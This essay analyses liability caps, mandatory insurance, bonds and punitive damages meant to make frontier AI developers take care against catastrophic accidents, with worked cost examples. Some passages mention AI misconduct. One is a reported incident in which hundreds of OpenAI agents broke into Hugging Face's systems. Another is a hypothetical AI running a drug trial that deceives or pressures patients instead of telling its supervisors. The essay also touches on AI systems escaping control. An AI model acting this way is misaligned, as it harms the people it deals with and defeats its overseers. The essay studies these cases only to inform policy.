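Trout had presented judgment-proofness as the main reason AI developers might take too little care, but was surprised to conclude that other problems matter at least as much. The basic model counts only the money a company has now, not future profits or anything its leaders care about besides money. Trout doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

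This is a guess, and $80 billion is only about 6 percent of OpenAI's current valuation, so it is weak evidence of how either of them would act with most of their company's value at stake. But Trout gives good reasons to think competition weakens the effect of liability. A start-up that falls behind may lose its investors long before a catastrophe happens, so its managers worry more about rivals than about a rare accident. Some industry leaders also appear to believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will shape humanity's future. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model.

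A race also makes precaution more expensive for the company than for society. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $3 billion in profit, but $2.5 billion of that would go to its rivals, so society would lose only about $500 million. If the testing prevents $1 billion of expected harm, it is worth doing for society. But a developer that had to pay for every dollar of harm would still skip it, so even a bond as large as the worst-case loss wouldn't make the developer do the testing.

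A developer may also care about more than its finances. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. These arrangements let the directors spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, but nobody has measured how much difference they make when a rival is about to release a better model.

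### How little insurance is available

In a filing quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any one insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a measurement of insurers' capacity. But insurers and brokers describe a similar shortage of coverage.

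Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells cover for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished in October. That limit would cover 0.05 percent of a $100 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it, but nobody does. Insurers that specialise in AI, which have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, also estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

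OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The company was considering setting aside investors' money to pay future claims. Like a bond paid from existing assets, setting the money aside could make it easier for victims to collect without giving OpenAI more to lose.

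Developers and their customers also have ordinary business insurance policies, most of which don't mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under such "silent" policies. Trout notes that courts usually read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so these policies may well pay for a chatbot's mistakes. They are much less likely to pay for a catastrophe, because they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one event.

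Insurers are now making some of the gaps in coverage explicit. Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that could use the existing exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected that exclusions will cause more disputes, and says it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them.

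Insurers have reason to be careful, because one faulty model might cause losses for thousands of businesses on the same day. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause such losses across different kinds of policy. This risk makes cover more expensive, because insurers can't back as many policies with the same capital. RAND also found that most recorded AI incidents involve misinformation, and that lawsuits are mainly about intellectual property. Insurers can use these cases to price cover for copyright claims but not for catastrophes.

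The market for AI insurance may grow. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares it with cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature. Even then, cyber insurers could price the risk but could not reliably check clients' security, so they did little to reduce the risk. CSIS proposes a government database of AI incidents as a first step.

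A rich developer without insurance won't necessarily take less care, since all its own money is at stake. But victims can recover only what the developer can pay, and no outsider has much money at stake in the developer's safety. Some insurers test a model before they cover it, which works as a kind of audit, but with limits as low as $50 million, they have little reason to investigate deeply.

### Full liability, a cap and a shield

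How much a developer could lose depends on the law as well as its wealth. No American statute specifically settles whether a developer must pay when someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe, according to PPC Land (2026), so courts would have to apply general rules. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would shield developers from liability for the largest harms.

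The bill defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would owe nothing for such a harm unless it acted intentionally or recklessly in causing it. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website before releasing the model. Ordinary liability would still apply to harms below the threshold.

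The next table shows what a developer with $200 billion in reachable assets would pay for property damage of different sizes under this shield, under a $10 billion cap, and under full liability. In every case, a court would hold the developer liable under ordinary rules, and the developer had not been reckless.

| Property damage | Full liability | $10 billion cap | Illinois shield |
|---|---|---|---|
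| $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $999 million | $999 million | $999 million | $999 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion | 0 |

Under the cap, the developer's payment stops growing at $10 billion. Under the shield, the payment grows until the damage reaches $1 billion and then drops to zero, so a developer could save almost $1 billion if an accident did slightly more damage.

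This could penalise a developer for limiting the damage. Suppose a monitoring system would stop a runaway AI agent early and cut the damage from $5 billion to $800 million. Under full liability or the $10 billion cap, the system would save the developer $4.2 billion in an accident. Under the shield, it would leave the developer owing $800 million instead of nothing, because the damage would be small enough for victims to sue. A developer that deliberately let an accident grow would lose the shield, but one that never built the monitoring system might not.

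The rules also lead to very different chances of the $100 billion accident used as the running example. The $10 billion cap works like a $10 billion bond, so the chance of an accident is 0.5 percent, compared with 0.05 percent under full liability. With the shield, liability gives the developer no reason to spend more than it needs to avoid being reckless. If courts considered any spending below $20 million reckless, the developer would spend $20 million, and the chance of an accident would be about 1.3 percent.

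These figures overstate the difference if the same precautions also prevent smaller accidents, because the developer would still be liable for those. Its owners also have a reason to take precautions to protect their business, whatever the law requires them to pay. Capped liability most weakens the incentive to take precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as safeguards meant to keep an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

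### The argument over the Illinois bill

OpenAI supports the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued for harmonised rules and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that might do little for safety. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology.

Uniform rules may well be better than fifty different ones, but that doesn't justify setting liability at zero, because a uniform rule could set it at any level. A better argument for a shield is that developers are judgment-proof for the largest losses. If liability for a trillion-dollar accident has only a limited effect on how careful they are, the public might gain by trading that liability for precautions a regulator can enforce.

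The Illinois bill requires little in exchange. The protocol must describe how the developer tests its models, what risks it would consider unacceptable and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer may black out trade secrets. Munis (2026) points out in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill has no measure for enforcing the safety plan. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for the most powerful models, or by letting a federal agency examine its models. Either would probably do more for safety than publishing a report, but the developer may choose which option to use.

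Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls this a very weak requirement in return for almost complete protection. He argues that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about extreme events. Weil is an advocate who has helped lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island draft bills that would increase developers' liability, but the basic model supports his view. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, adds that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

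Anthropic opposes the bill, although it would probably qualify for the shield. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing, which likely covers all the large American developers. Anthropic supports a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and would make developers liable for some serious harms to children.

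The shield is narrower than some headlines suggested. It covers harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harm from a model that acts without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Read literally, this wording excludes an ordinary cyberattack that a person carries out with a model's help, however much damage the attack does.

In April 2026 the bill was still in a Senate committee, with a deadline of April 24. Several experts thought it unlikely to pass. Cunningham told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. The advocacy group Secure AI Project had polled people in Illinois and found that 90 percent opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

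### Other proposals in the United States and Europe

Members of Congress disagree about whether AI developers should face more or less liability. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from most lawsuits over errors by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their software. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports that developers would have to disclose how their systems work and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. The professionals would remain liable. They can take the precaution of checking a model's answers, but they can't retrain the model, and they have far less money than the company that built it.

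At a hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. The senators were discussing a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the White House and the industry prefer voluntary commitments, which Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed as unenforceable.

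A week later, a House Democrat published draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that on the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Other proposals would require developers to carry insurance. The White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws, which could end some state experiments before anyone learns from them.

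The European Union has gone further towards liability for defective AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. It sets no cap, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. But victims have to show that the product was defective, and only individuals can claim, so a business that lost money in a blackout could not claim under the directive. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves claims the directive doesn't cover to each country's own law.

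## Capped liability with mandatory insurance for AI developers

The Illinois bill would free developers from paying for the largest harms and require little in return. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a liability cap modelled on American nuclear law, with much stricter conditions. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable, up to the cap, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or what the AI attacked or helped to build. Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability.

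A developer could still argue that the victims had wrongfully caused the accident or had failed to limit their own losses.

Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, even if a customer was running the model when the accident happened. This would avoid lawsuits over who was to blame. Because each accident would draw on one insurance policy instead of several, insurers could also offer the developer more cover. But customers would have less reason to take their own precautions, such as restricting what an AI agent can access. Trout relies on research suggesting that customers can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous.

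### How a cap can raise exposure

A cap normally reduces what a company can lose, but Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits a company's losses. If the cap is well above what a developer could pay, and the developer has to insure up to the cap, more money is at stake than under unlimited liability without insurance.

The table shows a developer that has $20 billion and could cause the $100 billion accident. It assumes that the developer's insurer can see the developer's precautions and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay.

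| Rule | Amount at stake | Precaution ($ millions) | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $20 billion | 104.0 | 0.25% |
| $10 billion cap, fully insured | $10 billion | 69.3 | 0.5% |
| $50 billion cap, fully insured | $50 billion | 149.8 | 0.1% |
| $100 billion cap, fully insured | $100 billion | 184.4 | 0.05% |

With the $100 billion cap, the developer takes efficient precaution even though it has only $20 billion in assets, because taking less precaution would raise its insurance premium.

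The argument fails if the developer could have paid more than the cap. A developer with $200 billion would spend $184.4 million on precautions under unlimited liability. A $50 billion cap would cut this to $149.8 million and double the chance of an accident. Trout suggested a possible cap of $200 billion, which in mid-2025 was far more than Anthropic could have paid. After its share sale, Anthropic may have about that much in cash. In less than two years, a fixed cap can therefore go from raising a company's exposure to lowering it.

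The effect of insurance also depends on how well the insurer can observe the developer's precautions. With a $100 billion cap, full insurance makes the developer with $20 billion more careful only if its premium falls by more than 20 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents. For a developer with $80 billion, the premium has to fall by more than 80 cents, which few insurers could manage.

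Trout reports that Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois shield, addresses this problem in forthcoming work, *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*. Weil would have the insurance pay only after the developer had used up its own assets, as Seshimo also proposes. The developer's own money then stays at stake even if the insurer can't monitor its precautions. But a large accident would bankrupt the developer before the insurer paid anything. Trout thinks Weil's approach could be the wrong choice if fear of insolvency distorts a company's decisions more than moral hazard does.

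A larger obstacle is that nobody sells $200 billion of insurance. Trout later estimated that insurers would provide at most $20 billion for one company. A single $200 billion policy would put at risk almost a fifth of the surplus behind all American property and casualty insurance. So commercial insurance can greatly increase a start-up's exposure, but not a rich developer's. If a developer has $200 billion of its own money, adding $20 billion of cover raises the total by a tenth. For an accident larger than that total, the formula in the running example gives about $5 million more spending on precaution and a 9 percent lower chance of an accident, even if the insurer can see everything the developer does.

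### Would a cap above $200 billion add any care?

Trout claims that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, because spending to prevent rare catastrophes responds little to higher stakes. To test this, suppose the accident in the running example did $1 trillion of damage, precautions worked as before, and the developer had to insure up to the cap with an insurer that could see its precautions and pay claims.

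| Cap | Precaution ($ millions) | Accident probability | Expected harm ($ millions) | Total cost to society ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 104.0 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 2,604 |
| $200 billion | 219.1 | 0.025% | 250 | 469 |
| $1 trillion | 299.6 | 0.005% | 50 | 350 |

Raising the cap from $20 billion to $200 billion increases spending on precaution by only $115 million, but it cuts the chance of an accident to a tenth of what it was and prevents $2.25 billion of expected harm. Raising the cap again to $1 trillion adds another $80 million of spending and cuts the remaining chance by four fifths.

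Spending can therefore respond weakly to the cap while safety responds strongly. Raising a $200 billion cap by 10 percent increases spending by about 2 percent but lowers the chance of an accident by 9 percent. Trout can be right only if the extra spending improves safety very little, and the 2024 paper has no measurements of this. The December 2025 article makes a similar claim about spending "beyond a certain damage level" but gives no figure for that level.

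The claim could still be true. Developers might run out of precautions that work. If that happened after they had spent $219 million on precautions, raising the cap from $200 billion to $1 trillion would increase the premium by $200 million without improving safety. Managers might also ignore a chance as small as 0.025 percent, however much the accident would cost them.

High caps matter more when precautions are expensive, because a low cap may not justify spending anything on them. If halving the risk cost about $350 million instead of $35 million, a developer with a $20 billion cap would spend nothing and leave the chance of an accident at 2 percent. With a $200 billion cap, it would spend about $1 billion and lower the chance to 0.25 percent. A $1 trillion cap would lower it to 0.05 percent.

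Less activity can also be a good thing. With the $200 billion cap, precautions and the premium cost the developer $269 million, so it would go ahead with a project worth $300 million to it, even though the project would cost society $469 million. Trout argues that AI's benefits to other people justify keeping premiums affordable, but here those benefits would have to exceed $169 million for the project to be worthwhile for society.

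### Why insure a company that can pay?

By December 2025, Trout no longer saw being judgment-proof as the main problem for the largest developers. Trout still wanted to require them to buy insurance, because an insurer might correct other problems.

One developer's safety research also helps its competitors. Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would reduce the expected losses of each of five developers by $20 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $100 million in expected claims. Developers also share a reputation. An AI accident like Three Mile Island could turn the public against all of them, but each would rather let the others pay to prevent it. Weil argued in a 2024 post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone is a poor way to get companies to pay for research that benefits everyone.

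Insurance could also correct for overconfidence. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A premium can help with this in a way that a full bond can't, because it replaces the firm's estimate of the risk with the insurer's. If a well-informed insurer fully covered the firm in the running example and could see its precautions, the firm would spend $184.4 million whatever it believed about the risk.

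An insurer that covered every leading developer could slow the race between them. If it required another month of testing from all of them, nobody would gain by skipping it. This would work only among the companies it insures, which probably would not include Chinese developers.

Mandatory insurance works only if the developer is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. If a developer owes nothing, its insurer owes nothing either and has no reason to care how safe the model is.

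Trout has a commercial interest in this debate. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks and offers cover for them. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he did the research before taking this job, and AIUC didn't pay for it. AIUC's founders also publicly advocate insurance, and wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with Trout. A law requiring AI insurance would probably bring business to a company like AIUC, though Trout's preferred design would give the largest policies to a different kind of insurer.

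### A narrow mandate with high limits

In the 2025 article, Trout compares two ways of making developers buy insurance.

| | Worse mandate | Better mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Mostly small, frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
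| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers may not leave out weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | An independent insurer with a high credit rating |

Under the worse mandate, insurers would compete for many small policies, spend little on studying the risk in advance, and set premiums based on claims as they came in. That may be a sensible way to price the risk of faulty chatbots, but a catastrophe could bankrupt an insurer before it had learned what to charge for one.

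The better mandate would face a shortage of cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at roughly 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. An insurer charging 10 percent a year would break even, before expenses, if it paid the full limit once every ten years, so the price must include a large charge for uncertainty. Trout expects the market to fail altogether for cover much above $500 million. Insurers are already withdrawing from smaller AI risks. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies.

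Trout's solution is for the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could make insurers cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more. Either would effectively be a monopoly, which has advantages here because no rival could copy its research or attract its clients with easier terms.

Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards of care low, because courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. Under strict liability, it would have to pay claims regardless of those standards, which is a good reason to combine the insurance mandate with strict liability.

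Trout would also ban pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive is cheap for the parent, but it moves money within one group and gives no outsider a reason to check the parent's safety. It does avoid moral hazard, because the company still bears all the losses. But a developer with $200 billion at stake would lose little of its incentive to prevent losses by buying $2 billion of cover from an outside insurer, so the ban is worthwhile if the insurer learns anything useful.

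It is less clear whether a $2 billion policy would make an insurer monitor a developer closely enough. Suppose better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent. They would save the public an expected $250 million a year, but the insurer only $5 million in expected claims. An insurer with the same policy for five similar developers would save $25 million if all of them adopted the safeguards. That might pay for a good team of engineers, but it is still only 2 percent of the public's gain. Insurers told Trout that they give policies above about $100 million far more attention than smaller ones, so a $2 billion policy would get close scrutiny by the industry's standards. The mandate would probably improve monitoring a great deal but still leave the insurer with much less reason to prevent an accident than the public has.

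A premium of 10 percent of the limit would be $200 million a year. The leading developers could easily pay that, but it is twice Cohere's annualised revenue in mid-2025. Trout suggests that if the rule also applied to smaller developers, the required cover could depend on the scale of their activity.

### A mutual and a tower of cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coverage tower, in which each layer pays only after losses have used up the layer below. Ordinary insurers, a mutual of AI developers and perhaps investors in catastrophe bonds would fund the lower layers, and the government would cover losses above them.

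The proportions in their diagram are illustrative, but the diagram gives rough limits. A catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. They call losses above $50 billion "societal-scale" and expect governments to provide most of the cover. On these figures, private insurance would pay at most about half the cost of the $100 billion accident.

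Many of the people behind this plan have a stake in it. It would protect developers and give insurers and brokers a new market in which the government took the worst losses. The plan's contributors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, OpenAI, Anthropic and AIUC, as well as academics and policy researchers, and not all of them endorse every claim.

The mutual would have to give its members a reason to take precautions, as well as share the cost of accidents. Suppose five developers agreed to split the cost of any accident equally. Each would pay $20 billion if it caused the $100 billion accident, so it would spend only $104 million on precaution, and its chance of an accident would be 0.25 percent instead of 0.05 percent. The other four would pay $80 billion between them, so they would have a strong reason to insist on better precautions or charge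 careless members more. If they can't tell who is careless, the mutual makes accidents more likely than they would be if each member could pay for its own.

Nuclear operators have made a similar arrangement work. Their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In one case described by Trout, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. AI developers might find such inspections harder to accept because inspectors would see their most valuable secrets, whereas nuclear operators rarely compete by inventing better reactors.

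A mutual of AI companies would also be fragile in a way ordinary insurers are not, because an accident that frightened investors away from AI would hurt all five companies at once, just when the mutual needed their money.

### When the insurer can't pay either

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also wants compulsory insurance, but mainly as an alternative to private safety auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil compares these auditors with the credit-rating agencies that gave high marks to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, because an auditor can lose a client by being strict. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it is too lenient.

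An insurer has a financial incentive to prevent losses only up to the amount it can pay. Weil points out that in an extreme catastrophe, the insurer is judgment-proof too. An insurer with $20 billion loses the same amount in a $100 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one, so its premium won't reflect the difference. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about the developer.

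Weil therefore relies on insurance only for losses that private companies can pay. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. The government would keep watching the most extreme risks, and Weil would have courts impose punitive damages for these risks after near misses, while the developer can still pay.

Weil hopes that insurance would reduce extreme risks indirectly, because many of the precautions against them, such as better protection against model theft and stronger containment during testing, also prevent smaller accidents. Weil argues that the worst catastrophes would involve the same failures of safeguards and containment that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. This is plausible for AI systems that escape control, but less convincing for biological weapons, because safeguards against them may do nothing to reduce an insurer's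 ordinary claims.

### What happened in cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make most AI systems much safer. They cite cyber insurance, where insurers have tried for more than two decades to reduce a fast-changing technological risk, with poor results.

Cyber insurers lacked data, because the law didn't require companies to report most attacks and companies preferred to keep them quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020 an unexpected surge in ransomware led insurers to double or triple many clients' premiums. AI incidents may be even harder to count. If a hacker uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and the insurer may never find out that a model was involved.

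Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks without past losses to study, including satellites and nuclear reactors. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of a risk, so a developer can save money by making its systems easier to examine. Trout adds that AI is easier to test than a reactor, since evaluators can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails.

Trout reviewed how well insurers have priced four kinds of catastrophe. The best result was for nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated one per 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, though the Three Mile Island accident, two years before the 1981 study, may have helped the insurers.

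Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't considered. Before September 11, 2001, many included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped fairly well with the COVID-19 pandemic, while insurers covering business interruption lost heavily. Trout concludes that a mandate should name the catastrophes it covers and require insurers to look for new ones. That would help with biological weapons or a failed power grid, but not with a kind of AI accident that nobody has thought of.

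Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable despite some large losses. Insurers can profit without charging careful clients less, as long as they collect enough premiums in total. Trout accepts that they also protect themselves by excluding many catastrophes.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers mostly can't tell which clients are careful. They rely on questionnaires that miss technical details, and competition discourages them from asking for more. They therefore set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a client that improves its security saves little. Cyber insurers also often don't know which safeguards work best. Fuel tank insurers could tell which clients were careful and knew which safeguards worked best.

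Trout responds that cyber insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and to require some basic protections. Even a crude premium can discourage risky activity, because a developer that does more of it pays more. In the running example, the premium would make a fully insured firm drop projects worth less than $2 billion, but any project that went ahead would still have a 2 percent chance of an accident. That remaining risk is a strong argument against insuring a developer for everything it could lose, but it matters less for a $2 billion policy held by a developer with $200 billion of its own money at stake.

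Insurers also risk receiving many claims at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of business AI systems, so one fault could affect thousands of insured businesses. Under a mandate with exclusive liability, those claims would go to the developer's insurer. This would make the risk easier to see and measure but wouldn't reduce it, and an insurer with only five clients couldn't spread the loss widely.

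Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how lawyers provided by cyber insurers sometimes keep an investigation's findings out of written records so that nobody can use them in court. This makes it harder for clients and insurers to learn what went wrong. Trout again proposes strict liability, since victims would not have to prove carelessness. But a developer would still have reason to hide evidence that its model was involved.

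Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. This seems most likely when the victims are customers, who pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. The objection is weaker for a catastrophe that mainly harms people who are not customers, many of whom could never have bought enough insurance for themselves.

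The last objection is that insurance might crowd out direct regulation. Weil sees it as an advantage that the government could set the minimum cover and check insurers' finances without needing AI experts. But a government without such experts would struggle to notice if insurers were doing a bad job. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened in cybersecurity, where regulators left data collection to the private sector and delayed mandatory reporting by about twenty years. Trout accepts the danger but gives examples of insurers helping regulators, such as car insurers lobbying for compulsory airbags.

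Both sides want developers to disclose more. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. But it limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and a penalty that small would barely deter a company with $200 billion. The reports could still give insurers and regulators some of the data that cyber insurers lacked.

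## Losses too large for any bond

A bond as large as the worst-case loss works only if someone can post it. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that someone could use AI to spread a worse virus. A loss of $16 trillion is 80 times what a developer with $200 billion could pay, and more than 14 times the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers.

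Extinction would be worse still. US regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, preventing the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive would be worth $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. Even if someone could post a bond that large, nobody would be left to collect it. Trout (2024) observes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such a loss.

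In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil groups extinction with two other kinds of harm that courts can't make anyone pay for: disasters that would stop the legal system from working, and disasters whose damages are too large to pay. An accident that killed a million people would do about $10 trillion of harm, using the value regulators put on a life, and most of the victims' families would get nothing.

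### Charging for the risk

A company that could not pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay the expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by its probability. Suppose the accident in the running example did $100 trillion of damage, about a year of world output, and precautions worked as before. Efficient precaution would cost $530 million and reduce the chance of the accident to 1 in 2 million. The expected harm would be $50 million, which any leading developer could pay.

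As before, a developer with $200 billion to lose would spend only $219 million on precaution. That leaves a 1 in 4,000 chance of the accident and an expected harm of $25 billion. If the developer had to pay that expected harm in advance, it could save almost $25 billion by spending another $311 million on precaution.

Two of the proposals below work this way. Trout would have the government charge developers a fee before they train a model, and with catastrophe bonds, developers would pay investors a yearly coupon. Weil would collect the money after a smaller accident, in the hope that one happens before the catastrophe. Friedman would collect after the catastrophe, but from the whole industry. Safety rules would require the precautions directly instead of charging developers.

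### Punitive damages after a warning accident

Suppose a developer's AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives or pressures patients into taking part instead of telling its supervisors, and some of the patients fall ill and sue. Their injuries are small compared with the harm that a system willing to deceive people might have caused elsewhere. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the developer also pay for that larger risk through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

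Write q for the chance of a warning accident that does harm h, and p for the chance of a catastrophe that does harm L. The developer should expect to pay qh + pL, the total expected harm, but a court can collect only after the warning accident. The damages D therefore have to satisfy qD = qh + pL, which gives

D = h + pL/q

If there is a 1 percent chance of a $100 million warning accident and a one in a million chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. The court can charge the developer for that risk only if the warning accident happens, so it must then charge $10 billion. Adding $100 million in compensation for the accident itself, the developer pays $10.1 billion, or 101 times the harm the accident did.

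Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula that divides the punitive damages among the people who sue:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is one plaintiff's share. N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, which is $100 million in the example. CP is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected, here 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million. If there is only one plaintiff and the last fraction is 1, the award is $100 million × 100, or again $10 billion.

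Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm a system did before its developer withdrew it. This works only if some harm of that size was nearly certain. In the example, the court would divide by $100 million instead of $1 million and award $100 million in punitive damages, so the developer would expect to pay only 1 percent of what it should.

The last fraction measures whether the small accident and the catastrophe have the same causes. EP is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions reduce this plaintiff's expected harm by 1 percent. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average elasticity for all compensable harms. If half of those harms come from deception, with an elasticity of 1, and half from billing errors,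 with an elasticity of 0, then EA is 0.5, so victims of deception get double shares of the punitive damages and victims of billing errors get none.

Without this link to the catastrophe, the scheme would reward the wrong precautions. Suppose a $20 million filter catches half of the system's deceptive messages before patients read them but doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. If courts always awarded $10.1 billion, the filter would save the developer $50.5 million in expected damages while preventing only $500,000 of expected harm.

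Under Weil's formula, the filter halves CT but leaves N unchanged, so the punitive award for a warning accident doubles to $20 billion. Because the accident is also half as likely, the developer's expected punitive damages stay the same, and the filter saves it only $500,000. Better training that halved the risk of both the warning accident and the catastrophe would save it $50.5 million. This works only if the court knows that the filter made warning accidents rarer without making the system safer.

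If the filter caught every deceptive message, nobody would sue, and the developer would pay nothing even though a catastrophe was as likely as before. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might eliminate the warnings without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The formula can't prevent this, because a court can't award damages unless someone sues.

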